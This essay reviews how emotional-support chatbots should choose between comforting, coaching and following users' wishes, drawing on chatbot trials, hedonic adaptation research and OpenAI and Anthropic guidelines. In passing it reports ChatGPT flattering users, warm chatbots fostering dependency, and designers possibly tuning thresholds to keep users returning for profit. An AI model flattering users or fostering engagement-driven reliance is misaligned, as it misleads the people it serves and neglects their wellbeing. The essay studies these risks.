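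On this view, an assistant should wait before teaching emotion regulation skills, because one bad evening is poor evidence that the user lacks them. A user with a recurring problem has more to gain from learning and may be less likely to find a good approach alone. In *Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, people who expected a problem to come back made less use of the strategies that psychologists consider healthy. That doesn't show that coaching would help them, since some problems recur because nothing works on them. Most of the study's effects were also small, and six of its nine predictions about situations failed.

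There is no separate step here for assessing how much control the user has over the situation, because control has predicted well-being poorly. Control still affects what the assistant can usefully suggest, since a plan is little help to someone who can't change anything.

### The first evening and the tenth

On the evening she learns about the promotion, the employee types in fragments and rates her anger at 8 out of 10. Nothing she writes suggests anyone is at risk. The assistant says this is rotten news, lets her go on for a few minutes, and suggests some slow breathing, which she ignores. When her messages get longer and calmer, it asks whether she wants to keep talking, take her mind off it, or get ready for the morning.

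She wants to get ready. She can't change the decision, because the company has already announced it, but she can still find out how her manager made it and what would count in her favour next time. The assistant could help her accept the decision and prepare her questions. The whole event would be hard to label "controllable" or "uncontrollable", because she controls only part of it. This is the first time she has mentioned trouble at work, so the assistant doesn't offer to teach her anything. When she says that's enough for tonight, it wishes her luck and stops.

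Suppose she comes back every evening, and on the tenth she writes that she is still furious about the promotion. The danger check matters more now, because ten bad evenings in a row may be a sign of something worse than disappointment. The assistant asks how she is sleeping and whether she ever feels hopeless. She says she is sleeping badly but doesn't feel hopeless. She rates her anger at 4, so there is no acute distress to relieve, and the assistant can go straight to asking what she wants.

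If she says "just to vent, as usual", the assistant listens. At a natural pause, it mentions that they have talked about the promotion ten evenings in a row and asks whether she would like to look at what keeps bringing it back. Suppose she agrees and notices that the anger starts at about four o'clock, when the colleague who was promoted, now her boss, runs the daily team call. She considers asking to report by email, applying for another job, and phoning her sister after the call on the worst days. She decides to phone her sister, and the next evening the assistant asks how it went.

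If she says no, the assistant drops the subject, though it might ask again after a few weeks unless she has told it not to. It should also offer rather than insist, because recurrence can be misleading. If she had come back for ten evenings because her mother was dying, the trouble would have recurred just as regularly, but the right response would have been to keep her company.

### Systems that adapt

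PAIR, the system that 19 young adults used for two weeks, is close to a working version of this idea, but it adapts strategies rather than aims. Quan and colleagues gave it a default strategy for each combination of intensity and control.

| | The user can change the situation | The user can't change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild feeling | Change the situation | Reinterpret it |
| Intense feeling | Turn attention elsewhere | Calm the response, for example by breathing slowly |

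Timing can override these defaults. PAIR tends to favour doing something about an event that is still to come, and reinterpreting it or calming down once it is over. On the first evening, the employee is intensely angry and can influence the meeting, so the table would suggest a distraction, but the timing rule would move the system back towards preparation.

The researchers based the column for control partly on the 2013 study and on Haines and colleagues, whose finding later failed to replicate. Their own trial couldn't test the table. Average valence rose by 0.37 to 0.67 points for all four families of strategies, but PAIR had chosen each strategy to suit the event, so nobody knows what effect the other three would have had. A proper test would give half the users the matched strategy and the other half a random one.

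The trial showed how much a flexible assistant depends on its memory. Twelve participants said that PAIR had forgotten things. One found that it treated an event from three days earlier as current, and another that it mistook occasional activities for habits. An assistant with these faults could miss a recurring problem or report a pattern that doesn't exist. Nine participants described corrections that didn't last, or eventually gave up correcting it. One shared less after getting repetitive advice. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a longer account of the trial, notes that a recurring worry may call for reassurance at first and practical help later. It recommends letting users inspect and revise what the system remembers, which would also let them correct its record of recurring worries.

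An assistant can also let users decide how it adapts. Jung (2026) surveyed 38 online students for *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* and found no agreement about the best chatbot style. An encouraging coach appealed to 37%, a calm mentor to 32% and a direct problem-solver to 26%. In interviews, one student said that extra empathy "would feel fake", while another wanted the chatbot to recognise the stress before offering help.

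Jung then showed 25 people three designs. In the manual design, students picked the chatbot's style. In the automatic one, the chatbot inferred their state and adjusted, and it could impose a break or a period of venting if distress continued. In the hybrid, the chatbot proposed a change and the student accepted or refused. Students found constant manual switching disruptive. They rated the automatic version as the simplest, but some felt they weren't in control. The hybrid was the favourite of 44%, the automatic version of 32% and the manual one of 24%. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

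The final version showed a card with a question such as "Switch to Empathetic Mode?" and a "Why?" button that explained the suggestion. Of 25 students, 88% preferred it to a chatbot that didn't adapt. However, the students saw only scripted demonstrations, and Jung measured whether they found the design clear, controllable and useful, not whether it improved their mood or their studies. The result supports the five steps' requirement to ask before changing course, but only by suggesting that people like being asked.

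Both systems treat the situation as a matter of the user and her feelings. Liu and Ishfaq argue that it also includes the other people involved, and that general-purpose support tends to treat different relationships alike. One of their participants told a chatbot how a particular person usually reacted to serious conversations, then worked with it to plan how to begin one and how to leave if necessary. The same plan might be useless with a gentler friend. By this argument, the assistant in the promotion example should find out what the manager is like before it helps with the questions.

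### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The leading developers have also declined to choose a single aim. In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do than about how long they stay, which fits the aim of following the user's choice. It added that ChatGPT should help someone think through a personal decision, such as whether to leave a partner, instead of giving an answer, which protects the user's own ability to decide. These two aims conflict when the user came for an answer.

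OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, contains a similar tension. It instructs models to help users pursue their own goals and to avoid flattery. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting people's ties to the real world, which discourages anything that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. By protecting users' other sources of support, this section fits the view that people should keep a range of ways to cope. But it conflicts with the instruction to help users pursue their goals when a user has thought about it and would rather confide in a chatbot. The guidance on self-harm, which OpenAI extended at the same time to cover signs of delusion and mania, corresponds to the danger check.

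In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. This resembles the hedonist's concern with the whole sum of pleasure, although flourishing is broader than pleasure. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude should then just provide it, but the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

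The test of reflective endorsement belongs to the version of the autonomy view that follows a person's considered wishes. Under this test, as in the fourth step, skill is something to offer people who want it. But Claude usually has to guess what someone would endorse, which brings back the risk of paternalism that Isaiah Berlin warned about. Anthropic tries to limit that risk by also telling Claude not to be paternalistic or moralising. It lets users who only want to vent turn off suggestions of professional help, provided there are no signs of risk, which is almost the same as the fifth step.

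Neither company tells its models to maximise how good people feel at the end of a conversation, but the models may not behave as intended. In a small check of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot on two invented scenarios, Jung found that ChatGPT acknowledged the user's emotion but soon stopped addressing it as it turned to the task. Claude's sympathy could sound formulaic, and Copilot's encouragement varied with how the user phrased the request.

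### Who sets the thresholds

Critics can object that a flexible rule doesn't settle the disagreement between the other views, but moves it into less visible decisions about how much distress is acute and how often trouble must recur. Suppose the employee arrives on each of ten evenings with her distress at 6 out of 10, and logs off as soon as she feels a little better. If one designer counts anything above 5 as acute, the assistant comforts her every night and she leaves before it reaches the later steps. If another designer draws the line at 8 and treats a third evening as recurrence, the assistant offers her coaching that evening. Both designers could truthfully say that their assistants relieve acute distress and build skill when trouble recurs. A company that profits from return visits would have a reason to prefer the first setting, and people outside the company might not notice.

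Errors in reading the user's emotions also make the choice less reliable. The second step depends on the user's arousal, or how stirred up they are, which PAIR estimated least accurately. Its estimates of arousal had a correlation of only 0.24 with users' own ratings, compared with 0.68 for valence. After a conversation, its arousal estimates were on average more than a point too low on the nine-point scale. An assistant with that bias would tend to treat users as calm when they weren't and start asking them to make decisions too early. PAIR used only text, so a system that could hear the user's voice might do better.

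Defenders can reply that a fixed aim also involves a hard choice, made once for everybody. A designer who always maximises momentary mood has decided for the user that the meeting doesn't matter. Hospital triage rules also have debatable thresholds, but people can argue about them because hospitals write them down. A company could publish the thresholds its assistant uses, explain at the time why it is changing course, as Jung's "Why?" button does, and let users set their own limits. Asking the user how upset she is would avoid much of the guesswork, though it adds a question.

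This reply works for a written procedure with visible thresholds, but not for a general instruction to use good judgement, which is closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic have given their models. They have some reason for that, because a model that follows rigid rules will sometimes treat a user's distress about her dying mother as a recurring problem. But a user who gets comfort for ten evenings cannot tell whether the model chose it as best for her or gave it without comparing it with anything else.

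The steps also aren't neutral, because they mostly follow the autonomy view, with relief added for people who can't yet choose. Outside an emergency, once the user is calm enough to answer, the assistant follows her wishes, and she can refuse the skill every time it comes up. Anyone who believes that an assistant should sometimes put a user's abilities ahead of her wishes would have to rewrite the fifth step and explain to her why the assistant may continue after she says "stop".

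## Whether a lift in mood lasts

If the passed-over employee talks to her assistant every evening, its sympathy may help her less by the third week than it did on the first night. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the fading of a good or bad feeling as its cause continues or recurs. It matters most to a designer who wants to improve momentary mood, because a user's rating of one conversation is weak evidence of how she will feel after the twentieth. Anyone who wants an assistant to follow a user's choices or protect her abilities also needs to know what she gets from weeks of comfort.

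### The hedonic treadmill

The theory began as an account of how people perceive things like weight. In the 1940s the American psychologist Harry Helson proposed that an object feels heavy or light compared with an average of the objects a person has lifted before. Each new object shifts the average, so someone who spends a week moving furniture will find an ordinary box light. As Luhmann and Intelisano explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (2018), Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this idea to pleasure in 1971. An experience feels good if it is better than what a person is used to, and it then becomes part of what they are used to. A pay rise, for example, pleases people until they get used to the higher pay. People could therefore stay happy only if they kept getting new good things, which Brickman and Campbell called a hedonic treadmill.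 They accepted some odd consequences of this view, including that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

The best-known evidence came in 1978, when Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure than the controls in everyday activities such as talking with a friend, which fits the idea that a big win raises the standard for everything else.

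In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated from this 1978 study's data that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which psychologists would consider a large difference. Many people nonetheless remember the study as showing that winners and accident victims end up equally happy. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert said this in a popular talk, and Collins, in *How happy is a paraplegic*, quotes his later admission that he had misstated the facts. The 1978 researchers had no ratings from before the wins and accidents, so they couldn't measure how far anyone had adapted.

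Diener and colleagues revised the theory using later studies that followed the same people for years. Most people's usual level of happiness is above neutral, and it differs between people, partly because of inherited temperament. Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and satisfaction with life can also change in different directions. In a 17-year German survey, 24% of people had a significantly different level of happiness in the last five years than in the first five. Germans who married were happier for a while and then, on average, returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most of their satisfaction. People who became disabled adapted very little.

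People also reacted differently to the same event. Those who were less satisfied with life before they married gained more from marriage and kept more of the gain, perhaps because satisfied people already had plenty of support. An assistant might likewise do more lasting good for someone with few people to talk to, although talking to a chatbot is very different from being married.

Lasting improvement is possible. Diener and colleagues cite online exercises that raised people's happiness for at least six months. But they warn that people may react well to an intervention at first and then get used to it, so researchers have to keep measuring over a long period. Most experiments in which AI comforted people consisted of one conversation or one written reply.

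### A baseline that moves

In a simple model of repeated comfort, an ordinary evening has a value of 0 and an evening with the assistant has a value of 10. The user feels the difference between the evening's value and her baseline, which is the value she is used to. After each evening, her baseline moves a fixed fraction k of the way towards that evening's value.

Lift in session n: Lₙ = 10 − bₙ

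Next baseline: bₙ₊₁ = bₙ + k(10 − bₙ)

Each lift is therefore (1 − k) times the one before. The table uses k = 0.2 and a starting baseline of 0. The last row adds a recovery, in which the baseline drifts halfway back to 0 before the next session. The numbers are illustrative, since k for comfort from a chatbot is unknown.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no recovery | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 | |
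| Lift, no recovery | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 33.6 |
| Lift, half recovery | 10 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 44.4 |

Without recovery, the lift has fallen by more than half by the fifth session, and her baseline has risen to 6.7. If she then stops using the assistant, her first ordinary evening feels 6.7 points worse than it used to, the next feels 5.4 points worse, and so on. Those losses eventually add up to 33.6 points, which cancels everything she gained. On a pure treadmill, then, using the assistant for a while and stopping does her no good overall. This follows from the second equation, in which every change in the baseline is k times what she feels. If the baseline ends where it began, her feelings must sum to zero.

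Recovery between sessions changes this. In the last row, the lift settles at about 8.3 points a session. When she stops after five sessions, she later loses less than 3 points in total, so she finishes about 42 points ahead. Whether repeated comfort adds up depends on how much of each evening's comfort she expects by the next evening.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most detailed evidence on how people adapt to an AI comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a steering vector to adjust how strongly Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, sought a relationship with its user. A steering vector is a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding this one produced replies with more humour, expressions of emotion,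 claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user, while subtracting it produced cold, formal replies. The researchers used five strengths, from −1 to +1, with 0 as the unmodified model. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when simulated users asked the model to change its manner.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK census signed up for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

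The participants who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. Adjusting for their mood beforehand, they felt 2.5 points better on average, on what is effectively a 100-point scale, after talking to a warm version (+0.5 or +1) than after talking to a cold one (−0.5 or −1). Mood after the warm versions fell by 0.12 points per session. Mood after the cold versions fell by 0.04 points per session, which was too small to distinguish from no change. If both estimates are accurate, the warm versions' advantage shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to about 1.8 in the twentieth. The advantage was therefore small from the start, and some of it probably remained at the end.

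Ratings of how engaging the chatbot was changed more. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 higher than the cold ones, and by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. In the model above, this is a loss of about 5% per session. About half of the narrowing came from people finding the warm versions less engaging over time, and the rest from people finding the cold ones more engaging. Both changes fit the treadmill theory, which predicts that people get used to mildly unpleasant things as well as pleasant ones.

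People did not find the warm versions any more helpful than the cold ones, and this didn't change over the month. They did rate emotional conversations as less helpful than political ones, and the difference grew. An assistant's usefulness may therefore fade more slowly than its appeal, though this is less certain when users want to talk about their feelings.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth strength of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model scored about +0.3.

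The month had no detectable effect on people's health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the warm versions, a difference that chance could explain. These estimates are precise enough that warmth is unlikely to have had more than a very small average effect over four weeks.

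But talking about emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health than debating policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations. In the single-session trial, the topic made no difference a month later. People who discussed emotions daily ended up about as well as those who had one session, while people who debated policy daily ended up slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took time people could have used better, without directly harming them. This interpretation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

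### Liking it less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but not always. A compulsive gambler may enjoy betting less each year and yet find it harder to stay away.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this separation between liking and wanting. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting by how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions. By the end, people who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

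After the last session, the researchers also invited participants to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took time and was unpaid. Forty-four percent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, but did not differ significantly on average between the warm and cold versions.

People can become more attached to each other as the first excitement fades, and this isn't considered a disorder. Kirk and colleagues think their result is more worrying because participants also felt less connected and less understood over the weeks, especially with the warmer versions. But the rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Opponent-process theory, an older theory of adaptation that Luhmann and Intelisano also review, could explain some of this rise. According to the theory, the end of something pleasant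 automatically sets off a short-lived unpleasant reaction, such as the low that a new couple feel on parting after a date. If so, the sadness might pass within a few days of losing the chatbot.

The researchers also grouped people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Twenty-three percent liked the chatbot less and wanted it more, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. But the method counts only the direction of each trend, so it groups someone whose liking fell slightly and whose wanting rose slightly with someone in real difficulty. The grouping also isn't based on any evidence that people neglected work or friends.

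Wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less was no more common than chance would predict. Across all groups, about 68% of participants wanted it more and 41% liked it less. If the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show both, but only 23% did. For most people, liking and wanting still tended to move together.

The comparison between versions is stronger evidence, because everyone was assessed by the same crude method. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. The figure was one in 11 when emotional conversations with a warm version were compared with policy debates with a cold one. A warm manner seems to push some people towards wanting a chatbot they enjoy less, even if few of them are harmed.

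### Trials with other comparisons

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one chatbot with another, which can't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. Several other trials are relevant to that question.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab's 28-day ChatGPT experiment, in which people became more willing to confide in an AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a type of topic and either text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so something else, such as the season, could have caused either change.

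Participants talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, but some averaged as much as 28 minutes. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for people's starting levels on these measures. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, though, so people may have talked to it more because they were having a bad month. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but these advantages faded among people who used it for longer each day.

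The largest trial had the worst results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the controls, and ate dinner alone more often. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the study included 12,365 people, and those assigned to talk to an AI still rated such conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

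These effects may still be small. According to the trial's preregistration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the planned sample would be large enough to detect a difference of just 0.06 standard deviations, and the final sample was larger. A difference of that size would matter if it applied to millions of people but would be hard to notice in any one of them.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. The questions covered both wanting and needing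 company "right now", so this could mean that Replika made people more sociable or that it left them needing someone to talk to.

A two-week trial with students showed most clearly that mood can improve without loneliness easing. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students who texted a chatbot had less negative mood but were no less lonely at the end, while those who texted another student were less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li, one of the researchers, thinks the chance to give support is part of what relieves loneliness.

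| Trial | Length | Chatbot use compared with | Result for loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder version of the chatbot | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | The start of the study | Slightly less lonely, but socialised less |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No difference |
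| UBC News | 2 weeks | Texting another student | Only the human partner helped |

The French trial and the Replika trial conflict less than they seem to. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial had 155 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it would almost certainly have missed a rise in loneliness as small as the one the French trial detected. The trials also used different chatbots, and Replika's users chose their own topics.

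Talking about personal or emotional topics was linked to worse outcomes in three of the trials. The French participants had to talk about personal matters every day, and they did worse than people living as usual. Kirk and colleagues' participants did slightly worse on emotional topics than on politics. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, once the researchers adjusted for time spent. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person less inclined to go out or call somebody.

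The instructions could also be the cause. Someone who has to find a personal subject every day may dwell on troubles she would otherwise have forgotten, and a daily diary might have the same effect. Participants talked to the chatbot because they were assigned to, not because they had decided they needed comfort that evening, so the results are better evidence about assigned daily conversations on personal subjects than about a chatbot that someone opens after a terrible day.

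However, people who seek out chatbots on their own haven't clearly done better over longer periods. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to use chatbots for company, and this use may have made them lonelier. The researchers only observed what people did, so they couldn't rule out other causes, such as a divorce that led to both loneliness and chatbot use.

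The trials had conflicting results on dependence. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people assigned personal topics were less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who talked about whatever they liked. Kirk and colleagues found more reliance after emotional conversations than after political ones. The different comparison groups probably explain some of the conflict, since people are unlikely to miss an AI that argued with them about government policy.

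### What fading means for each aim

A hedonist can accept all of this and still recommend comfort every evening, because hedonism adds up good moments, including relief that is gone by morning. Some evidence suggests that such relief can be repeated. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that people felt less lonely after a 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports a similar result when people talked to one every day for a week. People may also adapt less to small, frequent pleasures than to big events. *Hedonic adaptation*, an online encyclopedia entry, mentions a 2008 suggestion that regular exercise or religious practice has a more lasting effect on well-being than major life events do.

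The sum can be positive but tiny. If the 2.5-point advantage of a warm chatbot lasts for half an hour after each of 20 conversations, it adds up to 25 point-hours in four weeks, or less than a tenth of a point when spread over about 450 waking hours. No well-being questionnaire would detect that, so the hedonist can fairly say that the null results on health don't refute the reply. But a gain this small is easy to lose. If dinner with a friend feels 25 points better for an hour than dinner alone, one missed dinner cancels the month's gain, and the French participants ate more dinners alone. Comforting someone may be worth much more than the difference between a warm and a cold chatbot, particularly on a bad night, but the hedonist has to count what the person would otherwise have done with the evening.

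Adaptation is less of a problem when an assistant helps a user reach a feeling she has chosen for a particular occasion. If she wants a certain level of anger for a ten o'clock meeting, it doesn't matter that the feeling will be gone by noon. Adaptation matters much more if she wants to be less lonely this winter. An honest assistant would then have to tell her that nightly conversations with it may not achieve that, and that contact with another person is more likely to help. It should also ask her again from time to time what she wants, because a month of warm conversations can make people want more of them.

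A skill doesn't fade the way a pleasure does. A father who has learned to take a walk before answering his son can still do it in their fiftieth argument, provided he keeps practising. He may adapt to the calmer house and stop noticing it, but he and his son will still have fewer shouting matches.

The main lesson for an assistant that adapts to the situation is to save comfort for the evenings when the user needs it. In the model, five sessions spaced far enough apart for the baseline to recover fully would each give the full 10 points, or 50 in total, compared with 33.6 for five sessions with no recovery between them. Some theories of adaptation that Diener and colleagues discuss give another reason not to rely on sympathy when a problem keeps coming back. According to these theories, people get used to things that stop attracting their attention. The assistant's kindness will become familiar,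 but the employee will still have to pay attention to her new boss on the team call every afternoon. By the tenth evening, the comfort may have lost much of its effect while the call is nearly as unpleasant as ever, so she would probably gain more from changing something about the call.

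## Whether people can predict what will make them feel better

An employee who expects a missed promotion to spoil her year will want different help from one who expects to get over it within days. Psychologists call such predictions about future feelings affective forecasts. Users make them when they choose in advance how they want to feel or decide whether to open a chatbot or phone a friend, and designers make them when they decide how the chatbot will respond. If the forecast is wrong, an assistant can give people what they asked for and leave them no better off.

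### Why people expect too much of events

People predict whether a feeling will be pleasant, how strong it will be and how long it will last. The typical error, known as the impact bias, is to overestimate the strength, the duration or both. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of people who buy a new car because they overestimate how much pleasure it will bring and for how long, when they might do better to spend the money on something else.

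*Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) describes a study of a career setback much like the one in the promotion example. Psychologists asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be if the university gave them tenure (a permanent post) or refused it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 33 who replied expected to average 5.9 over the first five years after getting tenure and 3.4 after a refusal. Former assistant professors whose decision had come within the past five years averaged 5.2 if they had got tenure and 4.7 if they hadn't. The predicted gap was about five times the real one.

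The recently refused group had only seven people, none of whom had made the forecasts. The same team's study of romantic breakups had larger groups. The 194 students who had never been through a breakup expected to be at 3.9 two months after one, while the 36 students who had been through one in the past two months averaged 5.4. In this study too, the forecasts and the actual ratings came from different people, and those who find breakups easiest to bear may have more of them.

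One cause of the impact bias is focalism, thinking about an event as if nothing else were going to happen. Wilson and his co-authors tested this with 27 football fans at the University of Virginia, about two months before a game. Some of the fans first filled in a "diary" page, estimating how many hours they would spend on activities such as classes, meals and seeing friends on a day soon after the game. All 27 fans then predicted how happy they would be if their team won or lost.

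After Virginia won, fans who hadn't filled in the diary were 0.1 points below their usual happiness the next day on a nine-point scale, though they had expected to be 1.4 above it. Fans who had filled it in made a smaller error, expecting to be 0.1 above and ending up 0.5 below. With so few people, the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance, but a study of 88 fans also found that the diary made predictions more moderate. In another season, when the researchers asked fans early in the week what they had been thinking about, 3 of 283 answers mentioned Saturday's game.

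People also overlook their own capacity to recover, an error called immune neglect. The name comes from the "psychological immune system", the ways people reinterpret bad news, mostly without noticing, until it hurts less. In one experiment, female students applied for a $25 job trying out products, and the researchers arranged for all of them to be turned down. Some believed that one business student had made the decision based on questions that had little to do with the job. Others believed that three business students had unanimously rejected them after asking relevant questions.

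The applicants predicted that their happiness would drop by about two points out of ten whether a panel or a lone judge rejected them. Ten minutes after the rejection, those rejected by the panel were 1.3 points below where they had started, while those rejected by the lone judge were back to normal. The lone judge's unfair rejection was apparently easier to explain away, which the applicants had not anticipated. The evidence is thin, since only 39 people made forecasts, but it suggests that a chatbot that quickly offers a comforting explanation may be doing something the user would have done for herself within minutes. She may then credit the chatbot with her recovery.

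These errors can lead to miswanting, which Wilson and his co-authors define as liking or disliking something less than one expected to. Miswanting can also result from imagining the wrong event. Someone who dreams of winning a million dollars pictures a mansion but not envious friends. Likewise, a user who asks for distraction may picture an absorbing film, then spend the two hours it plays thinking about her manager.

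### A dispute about how to ask

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argued that the usual research procedure makes people look worse at predicting their feelings than they are. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general". After the event, they ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and her colleagues suspected that many people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of the event. If so, researchers are comparing predicted feelings about the event with reported feelings in general.

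In one study, 394 students predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won the 2008 US presidential election, then reported their feelings after he won. When the later question was about happiness in general, supporters of both candidates had overestimated their reactions. When it was about Obama's victory, John McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings accurately, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one. In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

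In another of their studies, they clarified the general question by first asking students how they would feel about an exam grade in particular. Among students who then got a lower grade than they expected, this removed most of the bias, reducing the average error from 1.9 points to 0.6 on a nine-point scale.

The researchers also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The table shows how far people overestimated their feelings, in standard deviations.

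| Later question | Asked straight after the event | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 was clearly different from zero. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis omitted many contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some, and merged conditions meant to have opposite effects. Their corrections changed one figure a great deal. It was the figure for specific questions asked immediately, which rose from about zero to 0.50, according to Levine, Lench and colleagues in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). But the error for general questions asked later was still larger, so the main pattern held.

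The 2013 reply also included a new experiment. Ninety-four people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the full article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.3, which was not significantly lower than the predicted average. Those who first answered two questions about the article's style averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. Levine and her co-authors concluded that people can predict an immediate reaction fairly well. The experiment also shows that a feeling can weaken quickly once something else takes up a person's attention, which focalism leads people to overlook.

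Later research hasn't settled how well people predict the strength of a feeling. *Using emotion to guide decisions* agrees with Levine and her co-authors that people forecast their feelings about an event better than their feelings in general. But in *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, participants predicted stronger feelings about virtual-reality scenes than they felt when experiencing them. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that people overestimate in some studies, underestimate in others, and are sometimes accurate. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* still describes the impact bias as debated.

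The safest conclusion is that people overestimate how much a single event will affect their lives in general. If the passed-over employee predicts that she will be angry in the meeting with her manager, she is probably right, because the meeting will force her to think about the promotion. If she predicts a miserable year, she is probably too pessimistic.

### A chatbot that helped more than people expected

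With AI companions, people seem to make the opposite error. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot they believed was a person. Participants rated their loneliness before and after. They also predicted whether the activity would make them feel more or less lonely and connected, then reported afterwards whether it had. Both measures use 100-point scales, on which lower numbers mean less loneliness.

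| Activity | People | Loneliness, before → after | Predicted effect → reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 → 26.8 | 43.6 → 34.5 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 → 32.8 | 37.7 → 25.6 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 → 31.3 | 36.3 → 32.9 |
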